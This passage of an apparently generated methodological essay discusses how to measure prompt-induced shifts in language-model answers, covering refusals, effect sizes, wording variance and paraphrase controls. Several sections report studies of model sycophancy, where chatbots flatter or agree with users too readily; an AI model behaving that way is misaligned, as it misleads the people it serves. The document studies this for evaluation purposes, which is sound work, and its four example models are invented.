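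Analysts can reduce the bias by using only the items that the model answered under both prompts. C's average change on items 2 to 5 is 1.5, which is much closer. Recording the refusal as a neutral 4 would give 1.2 again. A more cautious method is to calculate the shift using the highest and lowest possible values of the missing score. The shift is 0.6 if that score was 7 and 1.8 if it was 1. A single refusal among five items can thus leave a range of possible shifts wider than the difference between C's and B's shifts.

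In one part of *Framing the Narrative*, the researchers told the models about the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education before asking the survey questions, then measured the gap between the answers given to liberal and conservative users. After retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of these prompts and for 48% of the questions without a user description. Most of the unusable replies gave an overview of the issue but no rating. Unusable replies made up 47% of the replies to conservative users and 37% of those to liberal users. The gap was 1.06 points with all usable answers and 0.90 with matched ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues decided that matching couldn't fix the problem and left Gemini out of this part of the analysis.

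Matching leaves out the questions that a model refused, and a prompt may have an unusual effect on those. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 72% of the abortion questions that came with a user description. Its gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.62 points with all usable answers and 0.58 with matched answers. Under the most extreme assumptions about the answers still missing after retries, the gap could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15. Those extremes are unlikely, and counting the missing answers as neutral gives a gap of 0.55. GPT-6 Luna had a gap of 0.68, and so few of its answers were missing that its range was only 0.676 to 0.682. Luna probably moved more than Claude, but Claude's range is wide enough that the opposite is possible.

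A prompt can also change how often a model refuses to answer. Before retries, Claude refused 25.5% of the questions from conservative users and 16.2% of those from liberal users. An average rating doesn't show this difference, so researchers should report the refusal rate under each prompt alongside the shift in ratings.

Software can introduce the same bias unnoticed. Bućan and colleagues first used a program that recorded any answer it couldn't read as neutral. When they corrected it to record such answers as missing, no main result changed by more than 0.124 percentage points. The mistake did little harm because so few answers were unreadable, but it would have mattered for a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

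### Dividing by a standard deviation

To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide a shift by a standard deviation. The resulting *standardised effect size* depends heavily on which standard deviation they choose. The four invented models have an average shift of 1.075 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of their default scores, 1.73, gives 0.62, which is the size of the shift relative to the differences between models. Dividing it by the standard deviation of their shifts, 0.46, gives 2.35, which is its size relative to how unevenly the prompt works. A reader who sees only "an effect of 2.35 standard deviations" could easily think it came from a much stronger prompt than an effect of 0.62, although both figures come from the same data.

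Standardising can also change the order of models, as it does in a study of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire of eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Three language models each used it to rate the same 838 conversations with two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user. These models were judging the chatbots, and nobody was trying to move them with a prompt, but the arithmetic is the same as for a shift.

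| Rating model | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Gap in points | Cohen's d | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.91 | 2.62 | 2.29 | 4.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 4.73 | 2.34 | 2.39 | 4.77 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 4.81 | 2.77 | 2.04 | 5.09 | 0.40 |

*Cohen's d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within the two groups. Gemini separated the chatbots by the fewest points but has the largest d because its ratings varied less from one conversation to the next. The last column shows this standard deviation, calculated by dividing each gap by its d. Gemini may have judged more consistently, or it may have used fewer points of the scale. Either way, its larger d doesn't mean that it found a larger difference between the chatbots. In one of the paper's earlier studies, people who read conversations from the same collection rated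 the chatbots 1.39 points apart, with a d of 2.32.

The same thing can happen when prompts do move the models. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet the user's ideology had a partial eta squared of only 0.102 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.176 for Claude Haiku 5.5. *Partial eta squared* is a factor's share of the variance after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. It can be larger for the model that moved less if that model's answers vary less for other reasons.

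Shifts measured in scale points avoid this problem as long as all the models use the same scale. Researchers who need a standardised figure can divide every model's shift by one common standard deviation, which leaves the order of the models unchanged, and report which standard deviation they used.

### Studies that report both level and shift

Huang, Fu and Ren designed SyPS to separate how sycophantic a model is by default from how much its sycophancy depends on the user's manner. They tested nine open-weight models on requests for advice, statements with unsupported assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster behaved badly. Each item came in eight versions. One was neutral, six added a line that expressed, for example, distress or a wish for reassurance, and one included an instruction to judge independently. Sycophantic answers scored 1 and all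 others scored 0.

The baseline score is the proportion of sycophantic answers to the neutral version. The sensitivity score compares all 28 possible pairs of versions of an item and finds the proportion of pairs in which the two answers scored differently:

$$\text{Baseline}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_{mi0} \qquad\qquad \text{Sensitivity}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{28}\sum_{a<b} \left|S_{mia} - S_{mib}\right|$$

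Here $S$ is the score of an answer, $N$ is the number of items, and $a$ and $b$ are any two of the eight versions. Huang and colleagues found that the two scores measured different things. Some models were sycophantic whichever version they received, while others scored lower on the neutral version but changed more between versions.

The sensitivity score, however, doesn't show whether prompts make a model more or less sycophantic. If a model is sycophantic in only one version of an item, such as one where the user is in distress, 7 of the 28 pairs of versions differ and the item scores 0.25. The score is the same if the model is sycophantic in every version except the one that asks for independent judgment. Random variation between answers also raises the score. The paper's signed shifts from the neutral version are therefore more informative. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress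 often made the models more sycophantic, and the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

Fu and colleagues tested how models respond when an operator and a user prompt them toward different political views. They asked models to comment on 450 short news items about political issues. Some prompts described the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included an opinion from the user, and some did both. Five of the models also did the task with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt. The researchers measured each shift from the default in the same setting, so they compared a model given a right-wing persona only with itself under that persona.

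The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the models' levels, but at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts that users caused. An operator could therefore change a model's starting position without making the model much harder for users to move. This finding comes from three personas and five models, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent sycophancy by giving a chatbot a firm character. More generally, one prompt can change a model's level while leaving its response to another prompt almost unchanged.

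Which models moved most in this study depended on the kind of prompt. Across all thirteen models without personas, those that responded more to the user's political type tended to respond less to the user's opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Each response was measured as the difference between a model's answers to right-wing and left-wing signals. For Llama 3.3 70B, this was 4.6 points with political types and 10.3 with opinions. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15.8 with political types and −5.2 with opinions, so Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. An analysis that ignored direction would have counted this as moderate compliance. Comparisons of how easily models move therefore need to specify the prompt.

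In the human-rights study by Samway and colleagues, the steerability score is the distance between a model's levels under two opposed prompts. This score has an advantage over a single shift from the default because the default condition had no system prompt, so each shift mixes the effect of the instruction with any effect of having a system prompt at all. If any system prompt raised support for limiting rights by 0.3 points, the upward shift would be 0.3 points too large and the downward shift 0.3 points too small, but the distance between the two steered levels would stay the same.

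Reporting all three levels keeps both kinds of information. Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 2.27 by default, rose by about 2.7 points under the prompt to defend government authority. It could have fallen by at most 1.27 under the prompt to defend individual rights, since the scale starts at 1. A company that wanted to make a model more protective of rights would learn little from Gemma's high steerability score, because most of the movement was in the opposite direction.

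### What a small shift can mean

The chief objection to ranking models by their shifts is that a small shift has several possible explanations, which call for opposite decisions. The model may be robust, keeping a sound judgment under pressure. It may be poor at following instructions. Or its default score may already have been close to the score the prompt was meant to produce.

A model's score under the intervention helps assess the last possibility. Of the invented models, A moved least but reached 6.7 out of 7, while D moved more than twice as far and reached only 3.4. Bućan and colleagues also distinguish how far a model moved from how close it came to the target. Their extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the left-wing one by 38, but the models ended closer to the left-wing target, 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-wing one. The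 larger shift to the right doesn't by itself show that models are easier to push that way, because nearly all of them started on the left and had less distance to cover to the left-wing target.

The researchers conclude that the asymmetry comes from where the models started, not from their being easier to move right. This explanation fits the economic axis but not the authority–liberty axis. On that axis, the models' average default was about 56 out of 100, leaving 56 points of room towards authority and 44 towards liberty. Prompts moved them 50 points towards authority and only 29 towards liberty. The 12-point difference in room can't fully account for the 21-point difference in movement.

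To tell whether a model is robust or failing to follow instructions, researchers need to try other prompts. Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B barely reacted to users' opinions, with a gap of 1.1 points on a 20-point scale, but responded more to their political type, so it was evidently able to adapt. Bućan and colleagues checked whether hidden refusals might explain why DeepSeek moved least in their audit. When they let it refuse, it did so on only 5 of 420 questions, so it wasn't choosing arbitrary answers because the format required one.

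A large shift is also hard to interpret. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave the neutral answer to 81.6% of the items in the audit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.4%. Some of Qwen's large dispersion may therefore reflect a switch from neutral answers to answers that take a side.

Whether movement is desirable also depends on who is asking for it. Huang and colleagues want a model to adjust its tone to a distressed user without changing its judgment, so they treat a high sensitivity score as a fault. An operator who has written a legitimate instruction wants the model to obey it. The best model for that operator might score high on a test of sensitivity to instructions and low on a test of sensitivity to users' distress, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference from the operator.

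Finally, the prompt may be at fault. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the extreme left-wing persona than under the next milder one. The researchers wrote only one text for each persona, so they couldn't tell whether the models reached a limit or reacted to something in that text.

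## The case for testing many wordings before comparing either

A request for candour can be worded in hundreds of ways, but researchers usually test only one, as Bućan and colleagues did for each of their personas.

Suppose a second team repeats the experiment on the invented models with a differently worded request for candour, and finds that C moves by 1.2 points and B by 1.5, where the first team found 1.6 and 1.0. Neither team has made a mistake, but each has generalised from one of many possible wordings. Until someone measures how much scores vary between wordings, we can't tell whether C responds more than B does to requests for candour in general or only to the first team's sentence. Default scores have the same problem, because the questions and the reference prompt could also have been worded in many ways. Adding items and runs doesn't solve it, since that only makes the average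 more precise for the wording the team chose.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) connects this argument to the study of cause and effect. The effect of a treatment is well defined only if all versions of the treatment work equally well. "Take 100 milligrams of this drug" comes close to meeting that condition, while "get more exercise" doesn't. An instruction to a language model always has a particular wording, so its effect combines the effects of content and wording. Researchers can define the treatment as one exact text, but then their conclusions apply only to that text. Otherwise they have to try several versions, either to check that the effect is stable or to estimate its average.

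### Early evidence and what has changed since

Researchers first studied the problem on tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalisation of a label or the punctuation after it. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on a task was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two formats. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format didn't guarantee a fair comparison.

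Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the words as well. In *State of What Art?*, they tested 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 rephrased instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average performance by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. One model came first on a task under one wording and ninth under another. A test's original wording could also be unrepresentative. On seven of ten language tasks, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation higher with the original instructions than its average across the paraphrases.

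Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied models' opinions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the Political Compass's answer options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also changed with how the researchers forced the choice, how they phrased the prompt, and whether they let the models reply at length.

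Later work suggests that light rewording now matters less, at least on some tests. Sakhawat and colleagues attributed at most 1% of the variation in political scores to differences among their ten opening lines. Messing gave newer models four wordings of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

The answer format still has a large effect on scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models identical questions with and without multiple-choice options. On a sycophancy test, the models avoided sycophantic answers about 20 percentage points more often when they answered freely. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free ones. Researchers also still use the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language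 Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, but limits its conclusions to where models fall on that test.

### Treating wordings as a sample

Researchers can use generalizability theory, the source of the earlier equation for a single score, to measure wording error and plan a study that reduces it. They first decide how widely the results should apply. If the results should hold for other questions and phrasings of the request, researchers treat the items and wordings in the study as random samples from larger pools. They usually treat the models as fixed, because they want to know about those particular models.

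The researcher next runs a pilot study, in which each model answers every item several times under every wording, to estimate how much variance each source adds. Averages for different wordings will differ partly by chance, so the researcher has to subtract the variance due to noise, as with baseline spread. Suppose that ten wordings of the candour prompt give a model averages with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and that noise alone gives each average a standard error of 0.18. The variance due to wording is then 0.35² − 0.18² = 0.09, and its standard deviation is 0.3. This standard error leaves out differences between items because every wording used the same items.

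The researcher can then project the error of a larger study before paying for it. For one model's shift, a simple version of the projection is

$$\text{Var}(\text{shift}) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{V} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{NVR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $V$ is the number of wordings per condition and $R$ is the number of runs of each combination. The variance of the true change across items is $\sigma_d^2$, the variance due to wording is $\sigma_w^2$ and the variance between runs is $\sigma_e^2$. Two of the terms have a factor of 2 because a shift is the difference between two levels, each with its own error. The formula assumes that scores vary equally with wording under the reference prompt and the intervention, and that no wording works better on some items than on others.

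With a wording standard deviation of 0.3 and one wording per condition, the middle term is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Its square root is 0.42 points, and adding items or runs cannot reduce the error in the shift below that. Using ten wordings per condition cuts this part of the error to 0.13. The table also includes the other two terms, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 for the item-by-item changes and 1.0 for run-to-run noise. Each design uses 400 answers per condition, so they all need about the same amount of compute.

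| Items | Wordings per condition | Runs of each combination | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.17 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the first design's error, while using ten times as many wordings cuts it by more than half. With one wording, C's shift of 1.6 points would still be clearly above zero, but A's shift of 0.5 would not.

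Comparisons between models also depend on whether the models react to wordings in the same way. If a weak phrasing lowers every model's shift equally, the error cancels when one shift is subtracted from another. If each model reacts independently, the difference between two shifts combines the errors of four levels, and its standard error is 0.60 with one wording and 0.19 with ten. C's shift exceeded B's by 0.6, which is only one standard error with a single wording and so no good reason to call C more responsive. Sclar and colleagues found a weak correlation between models' reactions to formats, which suggests that a good part of this error doesn't cancel.

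Messing compared the standard errors from his longer version of this projection with the usual ones, which are the spread of scores across items divided by the square root of the number of items. In his tests of safety and political ratings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

He also showed that collecting more data can make the usual method less reliable. He drew samples of different sizes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of answers from different models, and had a single judging model score them with a single prompt. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. The usual intervals came reasonably close with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value in only 78% of samples. The larger samples gave narrower intervals around the average for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the average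 over all the judges and prompts he used.

Researchers can test more widely without testing everything. On a set of 141 safety items, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and lower the error by only another 5%.

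A pilot needs more than two or three wordings because a standard deviation estimated from so few is very imprecise. If ten wordings give an estimate of 0.3, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.2 to 0.55. If three wordings give the same estimate, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.9, even if the averages contain no other noise.

### Comparing a prompt with a harmless rewording

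A paraphrase control tests only whether an intervention changes a model's answers more than an edit that preserves the text's meaning would. Yang and colleagues developed one for experiments that change a single detail of a text, such as a patient's gender. They first calculate the fraction of *tokens* (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) that the intended edit changes. They then have a language model paraphrase the original text while changing about the same fraction. Finally, they test whether the intended edit changes the answers more than the paraphrase does.

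The two edits need to be similar in size because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens reversed 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% reversed 14%.

Using a paraphrase as a control can change a study's conclusion. On 919 medical exam questions in which gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance, so the result is not clear evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. This difference was small but statistically significant, which is some evidence of a gender effect in the larger model.

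Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the smaller of two models and an edit that added exclamations and emphatic words.

Rerunning the original prompt would not have been enough to replace paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the original prompt, but in 12 of those the change was no longer significant when the researchers compared it with paraphrasing.

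Whether a study detects a real effect also depends on how it measures change. The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the percentage of items on which the answer changes. Mutual information and the phi coefficient describe how closely the answers before and after the edit agree. All three use only the model's final answers. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* instead compares the probabilities that the model gave to each option. If $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the probabilities of option $k$ before and after the edit, it is

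$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most probable answer is still "yes", so the item doesn't add to the flip rate, but the divergence is about 0.05. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is a symmetrical version that measures how far each set of probabilities is from their average.

Yang and colleagues tested which measures could detect a known kind of bias by giving models biographies of professors and nurses, swapping the gender, and asking for the person's profession. With 4,472 biographies, every measure showed a larger effect from the gender swap than from a paraphrase. With a separate set of 1,724, both divergences still detected the effect in Qwen3-8B, but the flip rate and mutual information did not. The divergences were also far better at detecting moderate effects in simulations where the researchers set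 the effect size.

Neither divergence shows the direction of a change, so the researchers used a regression to measure it. Changing a biography from male to female made "professor" less likely, lowering its log-odds by about 0.5. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so the bias was real and consistent but rarely changed the answer.

When candour is scored from 1 to 7, a shift in scale points already has a direction, because it is positive or negative. This is useful in practice because the divergences require the model's probabilities, which developers don't release for every model and which mean little for free-form answers.

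The control has to be adapted for a system prompt. If the reference condition has no system prompt, there is nothing to paraphrase, so a researcher can instead reword the questions or add an irrelevant system prompt of similar length, as Bućan and colleagues did with their apolitical persona. One irrelevant prompt isn't enough, though, because the same text, with the same quirks, accompanies every item. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate paraphrase for each item, so the quirks of individual paraphrases tended to average out.

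### Two attempts with safety tests

In 2026, a small team spent five days testing how rewording affects honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy in 14 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the questions, including typos, formatting changes and differences in tone. The team ran each original question 20 times and each variation four times.

The results were very noisy. More capable models weren't generally more consistent, and changes of tone didn't reliably have larger effects than typos. But in the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more between variations of the prompt than between repeats of the original. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made the answers more sycophantic, especially in weaker models, although a few old Llama models may account for most of that pattern.

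The team used only two questions each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and many scores were near the ends of the scale. Two questions with four runs each give eight yes-or-no ratings per variation for each model. If the true rate is 50%, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed all but very large effects. The experiment supports the case for testing several wordings mainly by showing how many questions and runs such a test requires.

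Gringras applied generalizability theory to a different source of variation. He tested models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three *scaffolds*, which are programs that split a task into steps or have a second copy of the model check the answer. Treating benchmarks and scaffolds as random samples, he calculated how reliably an average over all of them would distinguish between models:

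$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The numerator of the *generalizability coefficient* is the variance of the models' true averages. The error is the part of the observed differences between models that would change with other benchmarks and scaffolds. A coefficient of 1 would mean there was no such error. Gringras got 0.25. His figures imply that the true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points and the error has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

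The coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, partly because the calculation covered only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58. Gringras projected that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the original coefficient to 0.51, which would still leave nearly half of the observed variance as error.

These results don't measure sensitivity to wording, because Gringras didn't vary the wording as a separate factor. But they do show that wording may not be the largest obstacle to a general claim about models. Adding another benchmark may do more than adding another paraphrase to support a claim that one model is safer than another in general, not just better on a particular benchmark.

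### When a rewording changes the meaning

Critics of this approach can reply that paraphrases often aren't equivalent. If "be candid" and "be brutally honest" produce different scores, the model may be responding correctly to a difference in meaning. Counting that difference as wording noise would penalise the model for a correct response. The hypothetical framing in the 14-model project raises the same doubt, since people also answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones.

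Automatic paraphrases go wrong fairly often. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked theirs by hand, they accepted 90% for one group of tasks and about 84% for another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase of a medical case may subtly change its emphasis. They point out that such errors make their test more cautious, because the effect of the intended edit then has to exceed a larger amount of background change. That protects against false claims of an effect, but careless paraphrasing can also hide a real one, so a result that doesn't exceed the paraphrase control doesn't prove that the intervention did nothing.

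Messing's work on MMLU shows how much one bad wording can matter. His fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to longer replies, many of which the software cut off. He excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Without it, differences in wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies as wrong, the figure would have been 70%.

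Researchers can reduce the problem by having people judge whether the wordings are equivalent before anyone sees the scores, and by publishing the wordings they rejected. They can't remove it, because no sharp line separates a rephrased request from a stronger one. The range of acceptable wordings, like the choice of items, is part of what the study measures. A team that accepts only close synonyms of "candid" will find less wording noise than a team that also accepts "don't spare my feelings", but its conclusions will apply to fewer prompts.

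### When wording hardly matters

Testing ten versions of everything is sometimes a waste of money if wording accounts for only 1% of the variation. In Messing's study of MMLU, differences between questions were by far the largest source of error, so his method allocated the budget to new questions first and added wordings only after the new questions had run out.

Wording can account for little of the variation in single answers and still cause most of the error in an average. Suppose wording has a variance of 0.09, while items and run-to-run noise each have a variance of 1. Wording then accounts for about 4% of the variation in single answers. In an average over 400 items that all use one wording, the other two variances shrink to a combined 0.005 but the wording variance stays at 0.09, so wording accounts for about 95% of the error.

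The number of wordings in a study also matters. Messing's figure of 2.7% is for an average over four wordings, and by his formula it would have been about 10% with only one. In his safety test, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but he varied the instructions to the judging models, not the prompts to the models under test, so this result doesn't show that rewording those prompts is harmless. Another 12.4% of the variance came from judges reacting differently to the same wording.

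A pilot study is the sensible answer to this objection, because nobody can know beforehand whether wording will matter on a new scale. If, for every model, ten wordings of the reference prompt give nearly the same average score as each other, and so do ten wordings of the intervention, the researcher can use one wording of each in the main study and cite the pilot as the reason.

A company that has settled on the exact text of its system prompt has no reason to average over other wordings of it. The company needs to know how each model behaves with that text, although its customers will still phrase their questions in many ways. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly suggest that someone building a product should compare models under the best wording for each, while a model's developer may care more about performance across many wordings.

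Picking the best wording is reasonable for a product but misleading in a study of how models respond to an instruction. If the wordings' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten will exceed their average by about 0.46 points. A researcher who tried ten candour prompts and reported only the strongest would overstate the average effect of asking for candour by that much. A company that used the winning text would keep the gain, apart from any part due to lucky runs or items, so it should test the winner again on new items before relying on it.

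## Why studies disagree on how much variation is due to the model

Two research teams gave political questionnaires to language models in audits from 2026 and got seemingly opposite results. Sakhawat and colleagues attributed roughly 90% or more of the variation in scores to the model on almost every axis, while Bućan and colleagues attributed less than 3% to it.

The two results need not conflict. A variance share is a fraction of all the variation in one set of scores, and the researchers' choice of prompts creates much of that variation. Sakhawat and colleagues repeated the same questions or put harmless opening lines before them, so little besides the model could make the scores differ. Bućan and colleagues assigned opposed political personas, which spread the scores over most of the scale. Bućan and colleagues also give this explanation for the disagreement.

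The model's share of the variance can change greatly depending on which prompts a study varies, even when the differences between models stay the same. Suppose the models' averages have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, which is a variance of 25. If the averages under different opening lines have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variance is 0.25, and the model's share is 25 out of 25.25, or 99%. If the averages under different personas have a standard deviation of 30, their variance is 900, and the model's share is 25 out of 925, or 2.7%.

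### Calculating the shares

The four invented models are enough to illustrate the whole calculation. The table repeats their scores under the reference and candour prompts and adds those under a third prompt, which tells the models to always agree with the user.

| Model | Reference prompt | Candour prompt | "Always agree" prompt | Average of the first two prompts | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
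| A | 6.2 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.45 | 5.30 |
| B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.50 | 4.33 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.40 | 3.43 |
| D | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.80 | 2.27 |
| Average | 4.25 | 5.33 | 1.93 | 4.79 | 3.83 |

With $M$ models and $P$ prompts, the total variation is the sum of the squared distances between every score and the overall average $\bar{Y}$. It splits exactly into three sums of squares:

$$SS_{\text{model}} = P\sum_m (\bar{Y}_m - \bar{Y})^2 \qquad SS_{\text{prompt}} = M\sum_p (\bar{Y}_p - \bar{Y})^2$$

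$$SS_{\text{interaction}} = \sum_m\sum_p (Y_{mp} - \bar{Y}_m - \bar{Y}_p + \bar{Y})^2$$

Here $\bar{Y}_m$ is a model's average over the prompts and $\bar{Y}_p$ is a prompt's average over the models. Dividing each sum by the total gives its share.

We start with only the reference and candour prompts, where the overall average is 4.79. Two models' averages are 1.66 and 0.71 above it, and the other two are 0.39 and 1.99 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 7.37. Each model's average covers two scores, so the sum of squares for differences between models is 2 × 7.37 = 14.74. The two prompt averages are each 0.54 from the overall average and each cover four scores, so the sum of squares for differences between prompts is 8 × 0.289 = 2.31.

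The remaining variation is the interaction. If the candour prompt had the same effect on every model, model A would score 6.99 with it, its average of 6.45 plus 0.54. It actually scores 6.7, or 0.29 less. The squares of all eight such differences add up to 0.31.

| Source of variation | Two prompts: sum of squares | Two prompts: share | Three prompts: sum of squares | Three prompts: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
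| Model | 14.74 | 85% | 15.05 | 37% |
| Prompt | 2.31 | 13% | 24.16 | 59% |
| Interaction | 0.31 | 2% | 1.88 | 5% |
| Total | 17.37 | | 41.09 | |

Adding the third prompt cuts the model's share of the variation from 85% to 37%, even though the models are the same. The model's sum of squares barely changes, but the total sum of squares more than doubles because the new prompt pulls every score towards the bottom of the scale. Nearly all of that increase counts as variation due to the prompt.

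With two prompts, the interaction is only 2% of the variation, but it determines the whole ranking by shift, as the earlier equation for the shift showed. C moves more than three times as far as A, and that difference is part of the interaction. A study that reports a tiny interaction therefore hasn't shown that its models respond alike.

### Both patterns in one experiment

Real data can produce the same reversal. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They collected 100 answers from each model to each of ten prompts. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer, a measure they call fluency.

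| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Variation between answers to the same prompt by the same model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The interaction share for fluency is what remains after subtracting the other three.)

The ten prompts were a plain instruction, four minor variations of it, such as a rephrasing or a version full of typing errors, and five deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The paper gives the average for every model and prompt, so one can repeat the calculation for originality separately for the variations and the strategies.

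| Prompts included | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction and four minor variations | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Plain instruction and five strategies | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| All ten | 46% | 41% | 13% |

With the minor variations, the model accounts for most of the variation, as in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues. With the strategies, the model's share is half as large, even though the models' averages are slightly further apart, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points instead of 0.17. The contrast is milder than the one between the two political audits because the personas pushed in opposite directions, while none of the strategies asked for unoriginal ideas.

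Haase and colleagues give a narrow 95% confidence interval, 35.8% to 37.1%, for the prompt's share of the variation in originality. They calculated it by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it covers only chance variation in the models' answers. It doesn't measure how much the share would change with other prompts, and the table shows that the change could be tens of percentage points.

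### Other choices that move the shares

The choice of models affects these percentages as much as the choice of prompts. In the creativity study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per answer, while none of the other ten models averaged more than about 48. In the published averages for all twelve models, the model accounts for 77% of the variation in fluency, the prompt for 6% and their interaction for 16%. Without those two models, the figures are 49%, 17% and 34%.

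Models that are too weak for the task can also distort the result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the Political Compass with and without political personas. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre of the compass whichever persona it had. Only about half of its answers pointed in the direction the persona called for, which is what random answering would produce. Including such a model in an analysis increases the interaction between model and persona, because its score barely changes while the others' scores do, but its steady score isn't evidence of centrist views.

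Averaging before the analysis also changes the shares, as it did with the conference calls. The 77% for fluency comes from averages of 100 answers, while the 51% that Haase and colleagues report for the same models and prompts comes from single answers.

Finally, some analyses have a separate term for noise and others don't. If Haase and colleagues had collected only one answer per combination, they could not have separated the interaction from random variation, and the two together would have made up about 23% of the variation in originality. Bućan and colleagues first fitted an equation without an interaction, which left 9.3% of the variation on the economic axis unexplained. That remainder could have been mistaken for noise, but when they added the interaction, differences in how the models reacted to the personas accounted for 8.4 of those 9.3 points.

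### Prompts between a rewording and a persona

Most real prompts lie somewhere between harmless opening lines and extreme personas. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied one such case, which they call *deployment context*. This is the task a model is doing when it has to make a choice, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Unlike a persona, it doesn't tell the model what to believe.

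The researchers asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, for example by which had the more interesting culture or was more democratic. Each model made every comparison in all four contexts and in a neutral condition with no stated task. The researchers tested whether a model's choices on each question differed between each pair of conditions. They also tested paraphrases and different temperatures on one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

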